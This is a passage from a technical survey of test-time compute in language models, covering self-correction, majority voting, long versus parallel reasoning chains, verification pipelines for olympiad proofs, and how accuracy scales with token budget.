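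The programming result is more impressive. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where revision raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% without any test results to guide it. Before this training, the model gained only 3 points from revising. They trained it to revise only once, so it isn't known whether more rounds would help further.

### Reflection inside a chain of thought

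Reasoning models often check an answer several times before submitting it, which in theory is self-correction within a single response. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this checking changes the result. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests and had another model mark every point where a possible answer appeared. People who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks.

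More than 90% of reflections (the text between one possible answer and the next) left the answer unchanged. Most models turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 2% of reflections. The text after the first possible answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be more useful.

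A few points of accuracy can still matter. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which is about a quarter more wrong answers.

Training on reflective solutions helped mostly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues cut off long solutions at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and fine-tuned two small models on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflection for 0.3. First answers may have improved because a long solution shows several ways to solve the same problem.

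When the researchers varied the share of training solutions containing a successful correction from 0% to 100%, accuracy hardly changed. After a wrong answer, the trained models' next answer was still right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised the first-answer accuracy of two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but raised the benefit of reflection by 0.3 points or less.

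Reasoning models may still correct themselves before they reach a first answer. This study counts everything up to that answer as ordinary reasoning, so if a model notices an algebra mistake and fixes it along the way, the fix isn't counted as a correction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against extending the reasoning after an answer has appeared, as budget forcing often does, than against self-correction in general.

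### Getting stuck on the same answers

A model that revises its answer many times may keep returning to the same few answers. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, call such a set of answers an attractor. In their tests, an attractor was a group of similar solutions that a run had less than a 10% chance of leaving at each step.

They tested three methods on three open models, using two sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems and a set of puzzles based on games. The first method was Self-Refine. In the second, a form of compaction, the model solved the problem again from a summary of its last answer. The third, recursive self-aggregation, keeps 12 answers at a time, and the model writes each new one after reading three of the old ones.

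On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. The share ranged from 23.3% to 88.7% and was generally highest for recursive self-aggregation, perhaps because a run with more answers in each round is more likely to produce one that persists.

Settling down is fine if the answer is right. To find harmful cases, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which the same model used the same method on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs where both runs had settled, one run was stuck with only wrong answers and the other was not, so the model could reach the right answer but didn't always do so. They estimate that escaping these traps could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. In the formula above, a trap means that *a* falls almost to zero after a few rounds, even if it was high at first.

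Their remedy is to pick a model at random for each call, since one model may not share another's tendencies. Adding two much weaker models to gpt-oss-120b reduced the share of runs that got stuck within four rounds from 53.0% to 31.8%. Coverage rose to 3.3 percentage points above that of independent attempts with the same mix of models and number of answers. This is evidence that revision can reach solutions that repeated sampling misses.

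But coverage includes right answers that a run later abandoned. Simple mixing did not improve the final answers, because changing models also led runs away from right ones, raising b as well as a. A version that balanced the mix against relying on the strongest model improved the final accuracy of recursive self-aggregation by a little over 2 points on two of the tests. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may get stuck less often.

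### Proofs that a model checks itself

The best evidence for self-correction comes from proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) presents a system built for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system uses the same model for solving and checking, with different prompts for each.

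1. The model writes a proof. The prompt asks for rigour and tells the model to report a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews the proof and tries to improve it.
3. Acting as a verifier, the model checks every step and lists the problems. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification. It must not try to repair anything.
4. The model may then review this list and delete any complaints that are mistaken.
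5. The model revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times. If serious problems persist, the system rejects the proof and can start again.

Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. In a separate evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on new competitions, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena also ran Huang and Yang's system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

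*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to check its own proofs. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether those faults were real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing faults in its proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computation to label them automatically and trained the verifier on those labels. DeepSeek reports strong results in competition mathematics.

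Low starting accuracy is probably part of the reason revision helps on Olympiad problems, when GPT-4 couldn't reliably review its answers to school-level word problems. If a is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and b is the share of right answers it spoils, a model that is right 30% of the time gains as long as b is less than about 2.3 times a. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, b has to be less than about a twenty-first of a. Olympiad problems leave far more mistakes to fix and far fewer right answers to spoil, so even a mediocre critic can help.

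Unlike the instructions that misled GPT-3.5, the verifier's instructions also require it to identify a particular step and explain what is wrong with it. The model can then reject a false complaint before changing the proof, and meta-verification has the same purpose. Both should reduce b, and reducing b also produced most of SCoRe's improvement.

Requiring a proof to pass repeated checks makes it harder for a bad proof to get through. If the verifier misses a certain error 30% of the time and each check is independent, the error survives five checks only 0.2% of the time. But repeated checks also reject more valid proofs. A verifier that passes a valid proof 90% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, because they all come from the same model. An error that the model lacks the knowledge to detect may pass every check. Huang and Yang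 report from experience that the verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they didn't measure the miss rate.

Some of the gain may not come from criticism. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so step 2 helped partly by giving it room to continue. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure several times, and the comparison with 32 solutions doesn't equalise computation. The models were also two years newer than those that failed to correct themselves in 2023. These experiments can't separate the effects of better models, better checking and more computation, but they show that a model's own judgement can now be good enough to guide revision on hard proofs.

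For other tasks, the simplest test is to run one round of revision on questions with known answers and count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. The sample has to be fairly large, because a model that is right on 80% of 200 questions has only 40 wrong answers to fix, and a 10% fix rate would mean about four corrections. The first prompt should already contain every requirement, and the answer key should stay hidden until the revisions are finished.

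## Choosing between one long chain and many independent attempts

A model allowed 64,000 tokens for a question can write one chain of that length, make eight independent attempts of 8,000 tokens each, or do something in between. The best choice depends mostly on why the model fails and whether there is a way to check its answers.

### What eight attempts can achieve

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives eight attempts an 83% chance of including a right answer. At p = 0.001, the same eight attempts have a 0.8% chance, and reaching 83% would take almost 1,800 attempts.

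With a perfect verifier, a single chain eight times as long as a short attempt is better than eight independent short attempts only if its success rate exceeds the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. If each short attempt succeeds 20% of the time, that chance is about 83%. If each succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 0.8%, so a long chain that succeeds 1% of the time is already better.

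Without a perfect verifier, coverage overstates what separate attempts are worth. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. The chance that this answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 0.1, this is 71% when p is 0.2 but only 1% when p is 0.001. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes without making a passing answer more likely to be right.

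Brown and colleagues measured the gap with Llama 3 8B on MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They also chose final answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Letting the attempts vote

Majority voting needs no verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model write several chains of thought, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning. With 40 chains per question, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned a higher probability didn't help.

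Voting works when correct attempts reach the same answer and the wrong answers vary. If a model gets a question right in only 30% of its attempts, the correct answer will still win nearly every large vote as long as no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time. But if the model makes the same mistake in 40% of its attempts, adding more attempts makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

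*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) analyses majority voting on questions with two possible answers. Voting helps on a question if the model is right more than half the time and hurts if it is right less than half the time. Accuracy changes most slowly with added votes on questions the model gets right about half the time, so accuracy on a mixed set can rise and then fall. For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on 40% of the questions and a 45% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 59% with one attempt, 62% with seven votes and 49% with 101 votes, and it falls toward 40% as more votes are added.

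*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) lists two more weaknesses of voting. It takes many attempts when a question has many possible answers, and it is hard to apply when there is no short final answer to compare, as with code, where two correct programs rarely match word for word.

Running even a few tests can be a much better way to choose among programs than asking a model. Yang and colleagues had five models write three programs for each of 100 tasks, then compared selection methods on the same programs. Of the 500 sets of three, 457 contained a correct program. Choosing the program that passed the most of the task's sample tests gave 453 correct submissions, while asking the model to choose gave 376. Most of that difference came from replies that contained no usable choice. When the system kept the first available program in those cases, the model's total rose to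 437.

In mathematics, where there were no sample cases to run, using the model's judgement to choose an answer worked little better than voting. Across 292 sets of three answers, the model's judgement led to 186 correct submissions and voting led to 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

### Problems that need a long chain

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, designed a task in which one long chain can replace an exponential number of short ones. The model reads a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate networks of the same shape, and the model must find which of two end points is connected to a given starting point.

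Each network is a row of stages. At the start of a stage, a short path and a long path both lead to the next stage, and a third path is a dead end. The paths look the same until the model follows them. To write down the shortest route immediately, the model has to pick the short path by chance at every stage, from three paths at the first stage and four at each later one, where the extra path leads back. In a network with five stages, the chance of getting the whole route right is 1/(3 × 4⁴), or 1 in 768.

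A model with a longer chain can search instead of guessing, trying one path and going back to try another if it fails. The length of the search grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages, while each added stage makes a lucky guess four times less likely. If each attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success, it takes about 530 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. With one more stage, it takes about 2,100.

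Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of chain: complete searches, the routes those searches found without the wrong turns, and shortest routes. On five-stage networks, the model trained on complete searches always found a valid route, the one trained on the searches' routes did so 11.16% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes never did. On three-stage networks, the success rates of the two models trained only on routes closely followed the coverage formula over many attempts. For the model trained on complete searches, one longer chain beat several shorter ones at every total token budget.

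They also prove an exponential gap for a version without dead ends, in which the long path is twice the length of the short one. Let d be the number of stages and l the length of the short path. A search of slightly more than 2ld steps almost always succeeds if d is large. With fewer than about 1.5ld steps, each chain is barely more accurate than a coin flip, and the number of votes needed grows exponentially with d. So shortening the chain by little more than a quarter can make voting impractical. The proof assumes that each step can look up the neighbours of only one point, which is a plausible but not established simplification of how transformers work.

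Larger models showed a similar pattern on a smaller network. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described their plan. Voting helped little below that length, but once the chains were long enough, extra tokens helped more when used for additional attempts than for longer chains.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar advantage for written steps on long, multi-turn tasks. It compared having Gemma 3 12B write out its reasoning at each turn with voting among direct answers that used the same number of tokens. Voting helped slightly, but far less than reasoning. One would expect the same result when tracking cups through a list of swaps, because a hundred guesses at the final row can't replace working through the swaps.

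### Problems where more length adds little

Reasoning models already write long chains on competition mathematics, and extending them is often a poor use of tokens. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* tested three families of open reasoning models: QwQ, LIMO, and DeepSeek-R1 with its distilled versions. Each model answered every question five times. On average, the longest of the five solutions was about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy didn't consistently rise with length, and it sometimes fell on the harder tests.

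Mistakes may lead to longer solutions rather than result from them, so the paper also forced models to continue 40 times and compared the result with ten fresh attempts on 90 AIME problems. At equal token counts, fresh attempts gave much higher coverage for both QwQ and the 32-billion-parameter R1 model. QwQ's accuracy fell steadily as it continued, because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The R1 model stopped improving after about 10,000 tokens. When its original answer was wrong, it kept that answer in 72% of revisions.

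The paper also proposes a vote that favors short solutions. If c attempts give the same answer and their average length is l tokens, that answer scores

c / log l.

An answer with five votes averaging 4,000 tokens beats one with five votes averaging 16,000, but loses to one with six votes averaging 16,000. Length therefore matters mainly when the vote is close. With 16 attempts on AIME, this rule raised the R1 model's accuracy from 72.9% to 73.8% and LIMO's from 68.9% to 70.0%, and lowered QwQ's from 51.3% to 50.9%. These changes are very small, since one problem in 90 equals 1.1 points. The largest gain was 2.2 points, for an R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

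Length is more useful for choosing an answer when there are too few attempts for a vote. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several chains was right more often than a random one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics tests, depending on the model. Across all the tests, the longest chain did 5.4 to 18.8 points worse than a random one. A system that runs several attempts at once could therefore submit the first one to finish and cancel the rest.

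### Comparisons at equal budgets

Snell and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison in 2024, using a PaLM 2 model fine-tuned to revise its answers to MATH problems. With a budget of 128 answers, the model could generate one sequence of 128 revisions, 128 independent attempts, or several shorter sequences. A trained verifier selected the best answer in each sequence and then the best overall. It had to check every answer in a sequence because the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision.

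Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while a mix of revisions and independent attempts worked best on harder ones. Almost nothing helped on the hardest problems. Matching the method to the difficulty reduced compute by a factor of four, but that figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 additional answers per problem.

Sequential reasoning was the better choice for easy problems here, but in the network task it becomes the better choice as problems get harder. This is because the problems are hard for different reasons. Short chains fail on the network task because they don't have enough steps to reach the answer. Many hard MATH problems need a different idea, which revising a bad first draft may never produce.

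Later comparisons disagree, often because they limit each attempt differently. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models the same number of tokens for either independent attempts or a series in which each attempt built on the last. The series did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with a series of six attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

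However, each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is too short for many AIME solutions. A series can continue an unfinished attempt, while independent attempts have to start over. The 30.0% score seems to result from cutting solutions short, because in another study a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters scored 43.9% on the same competition with a single attempt. Most of the gaps on GPQA Diamond were much smaller. The result is good evidence for letting a model finish, but it does little to show that revision beats fresh attempts of adequate length.

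*UniT* (2026) also found an advantage for sequential attempts, in tasks where a model generates images. Refining an image step by step worked better than choosing the best of several independent images when both methods generated the same number of images. The comparison did not count the compute used to choose or check the images.

For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Yang and colleagues compared the cost of each method with the number of their 60 mathematics problems that it solved.

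| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | 5.1 cents |
| One answer, a critique and a revision if needed | 48 | 9.6 cents |
| Three answers and a vote | 50 | 14.4 cents |
| Three answers and a choice by the model | 52 | 17.6 cents |

The more expensive methods solved more problems, but all three cost between 2.1 and 2.3 cents per problem for each additional one solved. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either approach. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the problems with a single answer at 10.3 cents, so switching to a stronger model was better than either vote or choice at these prices. (DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which would make three answers cheaper than Opus.)

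Neither approach helped much on tasks in which an agent operated apps. Drafting several plans and carrying out one raised Flash's score from 78 to at most 82 of 160 tasks, while reviewing its work after every two steps lowered it to 55. Rance and colleagues likewise found that sequential methods using a single model didn't consistently reach higher coverage than 60 independent attempts, although methods that alternated between models usually did.

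### Waiting time, memory and attention

At 100 tokens a second, one chain of 64,000 tokens takes almost 11 minutes, and eight simultaneous attempts of 8,000 tokens take 80 seconds.

The long chain also needs more computation for attention. A chain of L tokens needs about L²/2 comparisons between positions in each layer, while n attempts of L/n tokens each need about L²/(2n) in total. For 64,000 tokens, that is about 2 billion comparisons per layer for one chain and 256 million for eight attempts. The rest of the network uses the same computation per token either way, so total computation differs by less than a factor of eight, but the difference grows with length.

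Eight simultaneous attempts may have the same peak memory use as one chain eight times as long, because they end up with as many entries in the KV cache. But they occupy that memory for an eighth of the time, and an operator can spread them over several machines or run them one by one. The long chain has to keep its whole history available until it ends.

A long chain also has to fit in the model's context window. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 131,072 tokens for an answer, but three of their five models couldn't fit a critique of that length as well, so the team couldn't test revision on them.

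Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* that a single chain also leaves much of a GPU's memory unused, which a batch of parallel attempts could fill. This matters most to someone running a model on their own machine, since a busy provider can fill that memory with other users' requests.

### Combining the two

Venkatraman and colleagues propose recursive self-aggregation, which runs many attempts in parallel and improves them over several rounds.

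1. The model writes 16 independent solutions.
2. For each of 16 new solutions, software draws four of the current ones at random.
3. The model reads the question and those four solutions, and writes an improved one.
4. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for ten rounds, and the system submits one of the final solutions at random. It could also take a vote.

Because nothing scores the solutions, the model has to recognise good steps as it reads, including useful ones in solutions that reach a wrong answer. If it does this well, good reasoning spreads to more solutions until most of them agree, though they can also agree on a wrong answer. Reading two solutions instead of one gave the largest improvement, and reading more than three usually added little.

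A larger group is more likely to contain a right answer at the start, but good reasoning takes longer to spread through it. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller group when there is time for only a few rounds.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA).

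| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Self-Refine, ten rounds | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | not tested | 48.2% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

The vote used 160 solutions, the same number that self-aggregation generates in ten rounds. Self-aggregation still scored 5 and 13 points higher on the two competitions, so its advantage seems to come from recombining solutions, not just from making more attempts. The vote did slightly better on SuperGPQA, which mostly tests recall.

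The equal counts make the comparison look fairer than it is. Self-aggregation also requires the model to read four solutions for each one it writes, and Self-Refine produced only about ten solutions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at self-aggregation. In four of five tests, a model trained only to solve problems did worse with self-aggregation than the original model. When the training also included problems accompanied by four candidate solutions, the model did better than the original in four of the five tests.

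### Dividing 64,000 tokens

The success rates in these examples are invented, but a developer can estimate real ones by running the model on a sample of problems with known answers at two or three chain lengths.

If a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time in 2,000 tokens and its errors are random, voting over three attempts raises the chance of a correct answer to at least 97%, and voting over five raises it to 99%. Five attempts use 10,000 tokens, and it is better to leave the other 54,000 in the budget unused.

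Now suppose a hard problem has many dependent steps and no way to check the answer. A chain of 8,000 tokens solves it 1% of the time, one of 32,000 tokens 50% of the time, and one of 64,000 tokens 60% of the time. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, eight short attempts have only an 8% chance of including a right answer, and a vote would probably miss it. Two 32,000-token chains are no better than one, because if they disagree, there is no way to tell which is right. The whole budget should therefore go to one chain. If answers could be checked perfectly, two 32,000-token chains would be the better choice, since at least one would be right 75% of the time.

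The final example is a programming problem with thorough tests, which the model solves in 20% of its 8,000-token attempts. Eight independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing a program that passes. Running them one after another and stopping at the first success uses about 33,000 tokens on average. Running them all at once is up to eight times faster but may use the full 64,000. After a failed attempt, repairing the program is better than starting again if a repair of the same length would succeed more than 20% of the time.

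## Measuring what longer thinking buys and where it stops helping

Giving a model four times as many tokens may raise its accuracy by ten points, leave it unchanged or lower it. Researchers measure the effect by running the model at a range of token budgets and plotting accuracy against compute. Accuracy mostly rises, but each gain usually takes more compute than the last, and on some tasks accuracy eventually falls.

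### Reading a curve of accuracy against compute

The compute axis on these charts is usually logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. A straight line on such a chart has the formula

accuracy = a + b log₁₀(C),

where C is the compute per question and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Gaining another g points takes 10^(g/b) times as much compute, wherever on the line the model starts.

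Suppose b is 19 and a question costs 1 cent. Gaining ten points multiplies the cost by about 3.4, to 3.4 cents. The next ten points raise it to 11 cents, and ten more raise it to 38 cents.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord finds such charts discouraging because a straight line on a logarithmic axis means that compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise in equal steps. Repeated sampling produces much the same line. When Brown and colleagues sampled thousands of answers per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) also rose in an almost straight line between about 20% and 80%. The shape of the line therefore can't show that a model is doing anything more sophisticated than guessing repeatedly.

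Ord's main example was o3, the OpenAI model that followed o1. It scored far higher than o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but its most expensive version used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. No version of o3 cost the same to run as any version of o1, so the chart couldn't show how much better o3 was for the same money. A new model that only moves the curve to the left reaches the same scores more cheaply, by a constant factor. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper curve, or by one that levels off at a higher score.

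Later that year, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord estimated how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from writing more. Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 at several reasoning lengths with an earlier Sonnet model, which Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord fitted a line to the reasoning model's scores to estimate its score with as few tokens as the earlier model used. Ord attributed any advantage left at that length to training and the rest to the extra tokens.

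| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the 28 points took about 30 times as many tokens, which gives the slope of 19 in the example above. Users pay for those tokens with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. Training may still have contributed more than the 18% of the MATH gain shown in the table, because without it the earlier model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. Ord accepts this and describes reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make long chains useful.

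### Larger tasks need more tokens

Costs can also rise because models take on bigger jobs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point in reply to Ord in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose one model spends $1 on a job that a person would do for $20, and its successor spends $10 on a job that a person would do for $200. The cost per job has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of what a person would charge, and progress of this kind could continue without making AI uneconomic. If the first model had instead needed $10 to do the $20 job, a little more progress of the same kind would make it more expensive than a person.

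Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for that second case and suspects that it explains only a minority of the progress in 2025, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. The essay's charts use invented data, so it offers a way to tell the two cases apart but no measurements of either.

Scores on a mixture of small and large tasks can rise in a straight line when plotted against token budget on a logarithmic axis, even if no single task has diminishing returns. For example, 100 tasks might each need between 1,000 and 10 million tokens, with 25 tasks in each tenfold range. A model that solves every task as soon as it has enough tokens will score 25% with a budget of 10,000, 50% with 100,000, 75% with a million and 100% with 10 million.

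*More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found evidence of this pattern in 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. It compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take. The token count grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so its cost relative to human labour would stay level or fall.

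This supports Redwood Research's reply in two fields where agents can check their work. But it counts only the cheapest successful run for each task, and users also pay for the failed runs. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. This rises much faster than AISI's own exponents imply, so it shouldn't be taken literally.

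### Curves for recent models

The broadest set of current curves comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026). They tested six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks, including FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (many academic subjects) and HealthBench (medical questions).

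Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. Software replaced earlier text with a summary when the context passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended if the model kept submitting the same one. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

The totals include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens at every call uses 10 million tokens in 100 calls, so these budgets are much smaller than they sound.

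The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level evaluators usually allow. The last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
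| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that extra budget helps little on either of the two software tests. But the gain on Terminal-Bench is small largely because the budget grew by only 37%, and its rate of improvement is close to FrontierMath's. HealthBench shows the clearest limit, since over 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing.

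To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If y is the score, the rate of gain at the largest budget is

(y(largest) − y(half of largest)) / log₁₀(2),

and they call anything below one point per tenfold increase a plateau. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a separate set of cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget.

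The rule is very sensitive, because one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points per doubling. Each Terminal-Bench curve is based on 430 runs, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as continued improvement. On FrontierMath, with 12 problems and five runs of each, one late success is enough. The agreement among all the models on Terminal-Bench is therefore better evidence than the result for any one model.

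These curves also can't fall, because a run counts as a success once any submission is right. For the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also counted only the first or the last submission. Scores dropped on most tests, and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because models that found a right answer kept it. Someone who can't check answers should expect results closer to the last-submission score.

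The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. The ten runs did better once the total reached about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three tests, they did better only when the total was at least 5 million. An agent working at a command line has to get far into a task before starting again helps more than continuing.

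Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task in only four of the six task sets that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. A test with a small token budget can miss much of this improvement. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, here the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models in its tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

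All these curves average over many tasks. OpenAI (2026) measured one for a single problem, Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model had already disproved the long-standing conjecture about the answer. OpenAI then ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute and plotted how often they succeeded. This curve avoids the ambiguity that Redwood Research identified, because the task stays the same size while the budget grows. But OpenAI chose the problem after a model had solved it, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often the models would solve other open problems.

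### Gains beyond the compute used in training

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks whether a reasoning model can make use of more compute than it used in training. If training used reasoning chains of up to 100,000 tokens, one kind of model improves up to that length and then stops. Another kind keeps improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

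The definition needs some care, because one enormous training task would raise the maximum without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. Two numbers then describe how well a model does beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain with the gain that the curve below N would predict. It is the number p for which

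f(N) + p (f(C) − f(N))

equals the measured score at compute C, where f is the curve fitted below N.

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 60% with that many tokens, and the fitted curve predicts 70% at a million. If the model actually scores 66% at a million, it has gained 6 of the predicted 10 points, so p is 0.6. If it stops improving at 2 million tokens, which is 20 times N, its ceiling is 20.

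According to Tillman, early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving once their reasoning reached about the length used in training, and developers began to overcome this limit only within the last year, perhaps only in some fields. AISI describes a similar change in cybersecurity tests, where until recently a larger budget seldom improved results because models lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes.

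Still, the public curves can't show how much of today's improvement lies beyond N, since companies rarely publish how much compute they used per task in training. A model might keep improving up to 10 million tokens because it extrapolates well or because its developer trained it on tasks of that size. The difference matters for safety testing because, if models extrapolate, someone with a large enough budget could elicit abilities that the developer never saw during training.

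The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, tracks how the curves have changed over a longer period in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Scores have risen at every budget, and the largest useful budget has grown, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Of the two kinds of progress Ord hoped to see, this looks more like a higher plateau than a steeper slope. AISI, by contrast, finds that newer models gain more from extra compute, particularly on hard tasks. MIRI also estimates that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to make up for it.

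### Why long chains look worse than they are

In raw data, long chains of thought are usually less accurate than short ones. Much of this gap would appear even if length had no effect on accuracy, because harder problems lead to longer chains.

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, however long it reasons. If four-fifths of its short reasoning chains come from easy problems and four-fifths of its long ones come from hard problems, the short chains will be right 78% of the time and the long ones 42%. The 36-point gap is due entirely to the different mix of easy and hard problems.

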